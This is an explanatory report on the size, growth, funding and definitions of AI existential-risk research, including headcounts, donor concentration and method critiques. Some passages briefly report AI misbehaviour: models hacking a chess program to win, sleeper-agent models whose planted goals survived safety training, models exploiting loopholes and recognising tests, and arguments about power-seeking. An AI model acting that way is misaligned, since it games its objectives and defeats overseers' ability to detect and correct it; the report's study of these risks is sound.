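# How people, money and attention are divided across AI existential-risk research, and where newcomers can make progress

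## What counts as AI existential-risk research

AI existential-risk research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, in which people can no longer steer their own future. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave and non-technical work on the laws, company policies and institutions that govern them. Most of it is part of the larger field of AI safety, which also deals with harms far short of extinction. Anyone estimating how much of this research exists, or recommending where the next dollar or researcher should go, must first decide what to include, and that choice can make a count many times larger or smaller.

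### The case for concern

Much of the concern is about power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that gain resources, influence or freedom from oversight because these help them reach their goals. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) set out the argument as five claims in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' 2026 revision, *Loss of control*, keeps all five.

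1. Humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. "Goal" means only that a system represents an outcome, plans towards it and changes the plan when it meets an obstacle. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems, because software that can carry a project for weeks is worth more than software that finishes a ten-minute task.
2. Systems with long-term goals may tend to seek power. Developers cannot yet set a model's goals reliably. When researchers asked some reasoning models to win at chess, the models hacked the chess program so that it declared checkmate. And for almost any long-term goal it helps to stay switched on, to keep the goal unchanged and to hold more resources.
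3. Such systems could succeed in disempowering humanity. One route begins with hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system doing much of the world's work, all with the same concealed goals.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards anyway. Companies and governments compete, and tests may fail to show how a model will behave after release. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted simple malicious goals in models and found that the goals could survive safety training while the models appeared harmless.
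5. Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

The fifth claim is about where effort should go, and its two adjectives come from a common way of comparing problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives, which helps indicate how much one more unit of resources would add. Tractability is how much progress a given proportional increase in resources would produce. As evidence of neglectedness, 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work across all major AI risks, about as many as work for one large conservation charity. Its case for tractability is weaker. It lists many promising approaches, but it also reports a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers called alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend) harder than other problems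 in AI.

The evidence for the other four claims is uneven, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. In many cases, models have exploited loopholes, pursued objectives nobody wanted or recognised that they were being tested. There is no substantial evidence that models have open-ended long-term goals or seek power unprompted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that no company had described a clear case of an agent seeking long-term power in real training or use, although some companies were looking. 80,000 Hours answers that such signs may not appear until systems are more capable. That may be right, but the central step still depends on argument rather than evidence.

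Critics dispute that step. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training rewards performance on the tasks at hand, and that secretly plotting against people does nothing to improve it. Richard Ngo has pointed out that only large-scale or long-term goals give a system much reason to seek power. Much therefore depends on the unsettled question of whether training a system for month-long projects also gives it goals that outlast the project. Belrose and Pope still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI for their own probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. This disagreement doesn't prevent a count of the research, because the definition depends on the purpose of the work.

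### The kinds of work and who employs the people

Researchers usually divide the field into areas something like the following. Most of the examples are ones that 80,000 Hours gives.

- Interpretability is research on what happens inside a neural network. In activation monitoring, for instance, researchers read a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions that its output might not reveal.
- Alignment training covers training methods meant to give a model the intended behaviour or values. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses, a model checks its answers against written rules and revises those that break them, and developers then train it on the revisions.
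- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can more easily tell which is being truthful.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. METR measures how long a software task can be before models fail at it half the time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that would enable serious harm.
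- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Anthropic's "sleeper agents", the models with planted goals described above, are one example.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on goals, reasoning and agency. Elliott Thornley, for example, has proposed limiting how far into the future an AI system's preferences extend, which in theory would let people shut it down.
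- Governance and policy work designs rules for companies and states. Examples are the frontier safety policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written for themselves, and proposals to regulate access to computing power.
- Field-building recruits, trains and connects the people who do everything else. MATS, a research fellowship programme, has a track for people with a strong mathematical background. The nonprofit FAR.AI brought together more than 300 researchers before a large conference in December 2025, according to its staff's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

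One project can fit two of these headings. The sleeper-agent study built a model organism and tested alignment training, so anyone who counts by topic needs a rule for where to put it.

AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all do this research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists groups for alignment, safety systems, preparedness and model policy at OpenAI alone. Nonprofits include METR and FAR.AI. Among universities, Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua publish the most safety research, if safety is defined very broadly. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are the newest kind of employer. Singapore's institute hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which maps research on "trustworthy, reliable and secure" AI and covers loss-of-control risk in one subsection of its chapter on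 risk assessment.

Joint projects also make these boundaries harder to draw. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, credited each safety paper to the organisation that appeared to have led it. By that rule, MATS had the most papers, with 48, and Google DeepMind had 42. Counting every safety paper with at least one Google DeepMind author raised the company's total to 107.

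### Three boundaries

No authority decides what counts as AI safety research. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write their own definition because they found "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out" (*How we define AI safety tools*). Most definitions in use draw one of three boundaries, each inside the next.

The innermost boundary includes only work whose purpose is to reduce existential risk. The middle boundary includes all frontier-AI safety, which is work to align, understand or secure the most capable general-purpose systems, whatever the researcher's reason for doing it. Efforts to stop criminals from misusing a chatbot fall within this boundary. The outermost boundary adds all other work on trustworthy or ethical AI, including fairness in hiring software, privacy, and the reliability of narrow systems such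 as a hospital's image classifier.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| Boundary | Papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, by four catastrophe-related topics only | 28 | 0.04% |
| Frontier-AI safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Frontier-AI safety plus AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

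The bottom row undercounts research within the broadest boundary, because Silva put reliability research in a separate class. The top row is a rough minimum. It covers scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, and control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy), but plenty of work on other topics has the same purpose. Adding just scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms raises the figure from 28 to 181. If even a third of the 761 interpretability papers belonged, they would exceed either figure.

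It is hard to tell whether these papers count as existential-risk research, because an abstract seldom states why someone did the work. When a second language model repeated Silva's classification, the two agreed on whether to include a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time. They agreed on whether that concern was central to the paper 85% of the time, and much of that agreement would have arisen by chance. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tried to score papers for relevance to existential risk but gave up, because language models did it badly and people could disagree with one another.

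Anyone counting researchers at the innermost boundary therefore tends to rely on something observable, usually the employer. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* includes organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or contribute significantly to it. This is workable, but it measures only the dedicated ecosystem, meaning the organisations, training programmes and funders whose stated purpose is AI safety. It misses university researchers who have the same aim but no such affiliation. The omission could be large. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the conference study could check, only 150 had a tracked safety organisation or funder behind them, and nobody knows how many of the other 804 were aimed at existential risk.

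Even the word "safety" does not settle where the middle boundary lies. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) defined safety more broadly, including robustness and uncertainty in any machine-learning system. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they had labelled as safety and kept 27.3% under the narrower definition, classifying nearly a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning.

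The outermost boundary has a different drawback for anyone allocating money or staff, because it joins two communities that rarely work together. In the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller built from 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The number of ethics researchers inside the boundary is therefore a poor guide to how many people are available to work on power-seeking AI.

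Some researchers object to drawing this line at all. Silva argues that it separates catastrophe from bias according to who is harmed, and reports that of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva's own rule, which assigns most work on social bias to ethics, creates part of the separation, but the rule does not affect the vocabulary count. The finding is a good reason to treat a boundary as a description of what someone counted, not as a judgment about which harms matter more.

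### A borderline case

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A paper on resisting them might present a new training method that makes a chatbot refuse more reliably when a user hides a forbidden request inside a story.

The paper clearly falls within the outermost boundary. It also falls within the middle boundary, because it tests a language model. Silva's rule counts resistance to adversarial inputs as safety for language models but as reliability for narrow vision models, so the same method tested on an image classifier would fall outside the middle boundary.

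Whether research at the innermost boundary counts depends on what the researchers want to learn. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made jailbreaks one of its favourite topics in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) because of concern about misalignment. It reasoned that if developers cannot make a rule hold today, they may be unable to make one hold in a far more capable system. The companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required that the model pursue a forbidden goal competently, over several steps or in varied situations. Blunders did not qualify, since the funder expected them to fade as models improved. The funder also preferred violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them over those an attacker provokes.

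By that standard, the story-trick paper is borderline. It counts if it tests whether an AI agent abandons a trained rule while carrying out a long task, but not if its only aim is to reduce embarrassing answers. A reader who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons could end humanity might also count it if the forbidden requests concern virology.

Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and adversarial robustness together make up 25% of the frontier-safety papers in both Silva's data and *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Excluding this work would therefore cut either total by a quarter.

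What counts as safety research also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and became standard practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting them all as safety research would overstate the field's growth, because the increase is largely ordinary product development.

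Every figure for people, money or papers thus depends on a definition of the field, and the most common mistake is to combine figures that use different definitions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses what its staff call "a very broad definition" and finds about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023. The newer country table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with a US author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide for 2019–2024. Dividing that total by the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's count gives about fifty articles per person, but this is misleading because the count leaves out most of the people who wrote those articles.

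## How many people work on it

The most widely used count, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time researchers make one. The analysis updates a count from 2022. Its method takes little more than a spreadsheet, and a reader who redoes the sums can easily find several of its weaknesses.

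### McAleese's method

1. List the organisations. McAleese searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, and used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. The technical list reached 70 organisations and the non-technical list 49.
2. Estimate the FTEs at each one. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". Where only some of the staff work on safety, the guess is meant to cover only that share.
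3. Add them up. The technical rows come to 629. Three of the groups have closed, and removing their 25 FTEs leaves 604.
4. Fit a growth curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. The tables hold only one headcount per organisation, so McAleese assumed that each had its 2025 size in every year since it opened.

The last line of the technical table still gives a total of 645, from before McAleese merged two entries for the same organisation. The non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the summary gives.

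| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth fitted by McAleese, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

The largest employer is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has 50. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research nonprofit, have 40 each. METR has 31, Apart Research has 30 and the interpretability company Goodfire has 29. Most of the other organisations have ten people or fewer.

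The active technical FTEs include 190 in miscellaneous research, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in large language model safety and 8 in agent foundations. These figures are rough because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on alignment training and much else.

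### How fast the workforce is growing

In the three years between the two counts, the technical workforce doubled, growing about 26% a year. The total workforce grew by a factor of 2.75, or about 40% a year.

McAleese's fitted rate for technical work is lower, partly because the curve covers fifteen years and includes a slow decade before 2020. McAleese also assumes that each organisation's size stayed constant, which flattens the curve further. Google DeepMind, for instance, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. When a reader objected that the total for 2015 was too high, McAleese agreed and attributed the error to this assumption. The 2022 post had assumed that organisations grew steadily to their current size, and its curve rose by 28% a year.

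That choice has a large effect even over three years. If every organisation in the 2025 table was already its present size in 2022, there were 386 technical FTEs that year and growth has been only 16% a year since. If each one started with a single person and grew linearly, there were about 160 FTEs and growth has been 56% a year. McAleese's count for 2022 lies between these estimates, which is a good reason to trust the 2022 and 2025 counts more than either reconstruction.

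But the two counts don't cover quite the same thing. In 2022 McAleese counted work meant to reduce existential risk, while the 2025 technical list also covers misuse, jailbreaks and robustness. It also includes more organisations, some of which may have already existed in 2022. Both changes make growth look faster than it was. Arb Research had the same problem in its yearly review of technical AI safety. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, and Arb explains on its *Methodology* page that "We looked harder and the field has grown." The reviewers estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, but they don't show how they got that figure. For technical work, growth of between 20% and 26% a year seems about right.

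The non-technical growth rate is much less certain. McAleese fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage rate falls over time and the 30% can only be an average. The 71% annual rate comes from comparing two counts with different scopes, since the first covered researchers and the second also covers advocates. Of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, 195 are at organisations that opened after 2022. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed then, yet McAleese's total for 2022 was only 100, though some of those organisations have surely grown since. Growth was fast by any measure, with the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rising from 45 to more than 300, but it would be a mistake to project 71% a year into the future.

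### Errors and their direction

Most of the known errors make the total too low. McAleese agreed with a commenter that the count covers only people at AI safety organisations. The commenter, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also found many Chinese groups missing and estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the technical table. The 2025 tables also have no row for independent researchers. The 2022 count included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, whom McAleese found by looking up authors on a specialist forum.

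McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 post to more than 100 in the 2025 post because the assumption about how organisations grow changed. If organisations grow steadily, as McAleese assumed in 2022, the 2025 table gives only about 30 people for 2016. One commenter reasoned from this increase that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were there all along, the current total may also be too low, and the true figure could be 50–100% higher. The current list may well be far too short, but the 2016 revision isn't evidence of that.

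University researchers are probably a much larger omission from McAleese's count than any missing nonprofit. The 604 technical FTEs include about 130 in university groups known for safety work, but a professor elsewhere who spends one day a week on safety isn't counted. In a 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese suspected that the number of academics was growing faster than the number of people at new organisations.

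*How much of ML research is about AI safety* includes 804 papers that had no tracked safety organisation or funder behind them. As a rough calculation, if each had four university authors and nobody wrote more than one, that would make about 3,200 people. The total would then depend on how much of their time goes to safety.

| Share of time on safety | FTEs added | Technical total | Overall total |
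|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 320 | 920 | 1,420 |
| 20% | 640 | 1,240 | 1,740 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 2,200 | 2,700 |

At one day a week, these researchers would more than double the technical workforce. The number of authors is an assumption, and some of them work at companies. A count within the innermost boundary would also include only the time aimed at existential risk, which might be a small part of that day. Still, an effect of this size is plausible. Among the estimates 80,000 Hours compared in 2022, one that included a share of academic computer science gave 580 technical FTEs, while one adapted from McAleese's list gave 267.

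The other big gap in the count is company staff. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees may work on safety some of the time. The two tables list a total of 110 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

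Using Olson's figure instead of McAleese's would add at least 260 people. For OpenAI alone, Olson's count is about eight times McAleese's 25. Six months of hiring cannot explain that difference, so Olson and McAleese must be counting different jobs. Olson's column also covers factual errors and harm to users' mental health, and the 373 probably include many people whose work has little to do with extinction or loss of control.

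Company figures also go out of date quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Team pages and paper author lists can take months to reflect such departures. Figures for government bodies can also go out of date quickly. The 2025 tables list 75 FTEs at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

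Some errors make the total too high. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing highly advanced AI, which would make the figure about 6. In 2022 another reader had already checked the non-technical list organisation by organisation and cut it from 93 people to about 55, mainly because several well-known institutes had few staff working on AI risk. Such corrections could remove a good part of the non-technical total, but they matter less for the technical one.

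Job titles can also mislead readers about who works on alignment. *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. By its narrow definition, the people who do are at the Alignment Research Center, in parts of Google DeepMind, or scattered elsewhere. Most other people in AI safety work on evaluations, policy, control or the behaviour of current models. One reply called this a significant overstatement and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including research on supervising more capable models and on how training generalises. Which count is right depends on whether lessons from current models will carry over to much more capable ones. Someone deciding where another alignment researcher should go needs to judge whether they will, because the total of 1,100 doesn't show this.

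The omissions look larger than the overcounts. Adding 640 university FTEs and 260 company staff to McAleese's total of 1,100 gives about 2,000, with some overlap between the two groups. This is not far from the guess of "a few thousand" that 80,000 Hours, which also considers 1,100 a likely undercount, makes for all major AI risks. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, makes a somewhat bolder claim based on his knowledge of the organisations. He is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. He also says that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) but that they remain unpublished.

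### The long life of "400 people"

For years, people used the figure of about 400 workers to show how small the field was. The figure seemed well supported because two sources gave it. McAleese estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents in 2022, and in December of that year 80,000 Hours raised its own estimate from 300 to 400.

The second figure is partly based on the first, because 80,000 Hours averaged three estimates and one of them was McAleese's list with minor changes. The other two were a count from a public database of people in AI safety and the estimate that included academic computer science. For technical work, the three estimates were 196, 580 and 267 FTEs, with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 312. For governance and strategy, they were 151, 100 and 81, with a geometric mean of 107. The two means add up to 419,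 which 80,000 Hours rounded to 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It attributed the rise from 300 to a better estimate, not to growth in the field.

*Summary of 80k’s AI problem profile* says 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 researchers were working directly on AI alignment, but the original figure covered everyone working directly to reduce existential risk from AI. About a quarter of them did strategy, governance or advocacy, so dividing a budget for alignment research by 400 would underestimate the money per researcher.

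In March 2024 Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what had happened to the figure of 400, which they dated to 2020. McAleese replied that it was from 2022 and suggested applying the growth rate of 28% a year, which gives about 580 people by March 2024. After the 2025 count, McAleese replied again with the new total of 1,100. Even so, in spring 2026 an overview of hiring in AI safety still cited the 80,000 Hours estimate as the latest good one. A reader of Todd's newsletter remembered an even older figure of 200.

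The current 80,000 Hours profile can lead readers to a similar mistake. It gives its 2022 estimate as 300, the figure before the December revision, and then cites McAleese's 1,100 for 2025. Growth calculated from those two numbers is 54% a year, or 40% with the revised figure of 400, but neither rate compares counts that used the same method. It is safest to quote a headcount with its year and its definition of the field, and to calculate growth only from counts by the same person.

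### Comparison with capabilities research

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares 300 alignment researchers with "plausibly 100,000" people working to make machine learning more capable, or about 300 for each alignment researcher. The larger number is a guess. The post supports it by citing attendance of 30,000 at one large conference, but many attendees work on medical imaging, statistics or other subjects that do little to advance the most capable systems. McAleese, who came across the same figure in 2022, preferred a far lower one and would have counted only researchers who advance the state of the art.

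The 373 safety staff in Olson's estimate were 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees, or about one for every 28 others. Those others include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, so this isn't a ratio of safety to capabilities researchers either. This ratio and the earlier one differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things.

The ratio is also misleading if only one of its two figures is updated. Dividing 100,000 by the 600 technical FTEs of 2025 gives 167 to 1, which would mean the imbalance had halved in three years, but capabilities research has grown too. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated its growth at 30–40% a year. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and technical safety by 26%, the ratio would have risen from about 330 to 1 to about 410 to 1.

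Such ratios show that safety is a small part of AI research, because no reasonable choice of figures makes the two groups close to equal. Since the problem doesn't require one safety researcher for every capabilities researcher, the ratios can't show how many safety researchers would be enough. McAleese compared the field with large technical projects such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major problem. But McAleese got the figures from a chatbot with web search, and the Human Genome Project had a well-defined goal from the beginning. A critic replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

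## How much money there is and who decides where it goes

Philanthropists gave between $415 million and $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and they will probably give between $1 billion and $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of this money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Both estimates start from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders kept by Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly. Footnotes explain where almost every figure comes from, so anyone can check and correct the sums.

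### Manifund's list

The 1 November 2026 version covers 13 funders. The first two columns of figures below are Manifund's, in millions of dollars. The last column is a lower estimate for 2026, based on corrections explained later.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Lower estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 675 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 0 |
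| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 63 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | 8 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 4 |
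| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 982 |

Coefficient Giving makes up 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Several of the others mainly pass on other people's money. Longview advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to make. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as its second funder in 2026. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, collects money from several donors and asks part-time evaluators where it should go.

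In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, SFF gave $41 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, since replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, gave $5–6 million. Manifund's grant database, Trace, lists about $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. The amount expected for 2026 alone is about half that total.

### Checking the largest entries

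Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than Manifund's. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking puts the year's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Manifund calculated its figure of $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one showing $324.3 million for AI and the other $85.0 million for a global catastrophic risks fund. Some of that fund's grants may have nothing to do with AI.

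The public lists are also incomplete, so adding up the rows in the database gives too small a total. The $351 million is more than the AI list's total for that year. For 2026, Manifund found three large grants that Coefficient had announced but not listed: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

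The two pages disagree about what Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and lists more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Coefficient's breakdown is more specific, and the funder should know its own budget best, so there is no good reason to subtract biosecurity from the row.

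A bigger problem is that Coefficient may take years to pay out what it commits. Redwood's grant runs for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, runs for three. Coefficient's total giving also suggests a delay. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), it was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. Of that, $1 billion was for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Adding $1 billion for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity takes the sum past $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or science. Either the $2 billion figure was out of date or Coefficient will pay part of the AI money later.

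If Coefficient paid every grant evenly over two years, its grantees would receive half of the 2025 commitments and half of the 2026 commitments this year, or about $675 million. The same method gives about $260 million for 2025. The two-year assumption is a guess based on a few large grants, but the resulting estimate is probably closer to what organisations can spend in a year than the headline figure is.

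The second-largest entry is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure from that announcement. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. AI resilience also includes the effects of AI on young people and defence against biological and cyber attacks, so even a complete list might contain little work on power-seeking AI. The lower estimate leaves the foundation out, which is surely too strict but avoids counting grants that outsiders can't examine.

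Most of the other large increases are targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and its current website gives no target for 2026. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Astralis said in an August job advert that it had mobilised more than $60 million so far and planned about $100 million by the end of the year. Manifund bases its $40 million figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund on private communications, but estimates $25 million in its own Trace database. SFF's figure is firmer because SFF has published its recommendations, although it lowered the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks.

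### A low and a high estimate

Some money appears in the table twice. Manifund warns readers about this but doesn't expect it to change the overall picture. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, many of them to people moving into the field. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing these two transfers and all of BlueDot's grants lowers the 2026 total by about $16 million, or less than 1%.

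Commitments and targets affect the total far more than duplicates do. The low estimate for 2026 therefore spreads Coefficient's grants over two years and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. It also replaces each target in the table with the amount already given or announced, or with the 2025 figure if there is no such amount. The total is about $980 million. The high estimate accepts every forecast in the table and comes to about $1.85 billion. For 2025, the same methods give low and high estimates of about $415 million and $566 million.

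Funding grew by a factor of 2.4 on the low estimates and 3.3 on the high ones. Part of the higher factor comes from counting funders that have no figure for 2025, such as Astralis, which was already making grants that year. The workforce probably grew much more slowly, by about 40% a year between McAleese's two counts. Some of the extra money will go to larger budgets for each researcher, because Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries.

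Dividing Manifund's $566 million by McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents gives about $515,000 each for 2025. But AI companies and governments pay many of those people, and some of the grants support university researchers whom McAleese did not count.

All these totals cover AI safety in a fairly broad sense. Macroscopic's programme includes the welfare of AI systems, and Schmidt Sciences supports academic research on "trustworthy AI". Nobody has sorted the grants by whether they are meant to prevent extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the total for AI existential-risk research must be smaller by an unknown amount.

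### Concentration by donor

The field depends more on Moskovitz and Tuna than a count of organisations would suggest, because Moskovitz also gives through funders other than Coefficient. Of the $63.13 million recommended in SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn funds $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The second table adds Moskovitz's two sums to Coefficient's giving.

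| Share of expected 2026 giving | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 54% | 69% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through all three programmes | 56% | 72% |
| Tallinn, through SFF and Lightcone Commons | 2% | 4% |

The second row is slightly too high, because other donors also give through Coefficient. Even so, it affects how to interpret the fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, which depends on the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis giving a combined $650 million. If they give only as much as the low estimate assumes, the field is about as concentrated as before.

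But donors don't have to make every decision themselves. Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. SFF had twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, divided into three tracks. It also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for faster grants. Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November, including people known for very different views of what would help. When Moskovitz funds these programmes, people outside Coefficient gain some say over how the money is spent.

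SFF had expected to recommend $2–4 million in its "Freedom" track but recommended $31.22 million, more than in either of the other tracks. The funders make the final decisions. SFF's chief executive acknowledged that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward, and in October SFF withdrew the rest of one recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements.

Few people make these decisions. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff, of whom 75 are at Coefficient Giving, and many of those work in operations or communications. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, so each would be responsible for about $23 million of the $1 billion. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. For a small donor, this shortage of staff time matters as much as the total funding, since the best opportunities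 may be the ones that large funders had no time to investigate. Funding totals don't show whether such opportunities exist or how much good additional money would do there.

### Spending outside the list

Manifund's table covers grantmakers. It leaves out most government programmes, most donated computing power and what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which is probably the largest of the three.

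Company safety spending can be estimated only from staff numbers. McAleese's tables list 110 people at four AI companies, while the Bloomberg column discussed in the previous section estimated 373 at a slightly different group of four. If each person costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, which seems reasonable for leading AI companies, the total staff cost is between $55 million and $373 million a year. The computing power they use could cost more than their pay, but companies don't publish that figure. Much of that computing also serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, an experiment on following instructions can make a product safer and easier to sell.

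Governments pay for both staff and grants. McAleese's tables list 135 people at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $27 million a year. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but their individual shares are not public. Adding the whole fund to Manifund's total would count some philanthropic money twice and some company money as government spending.

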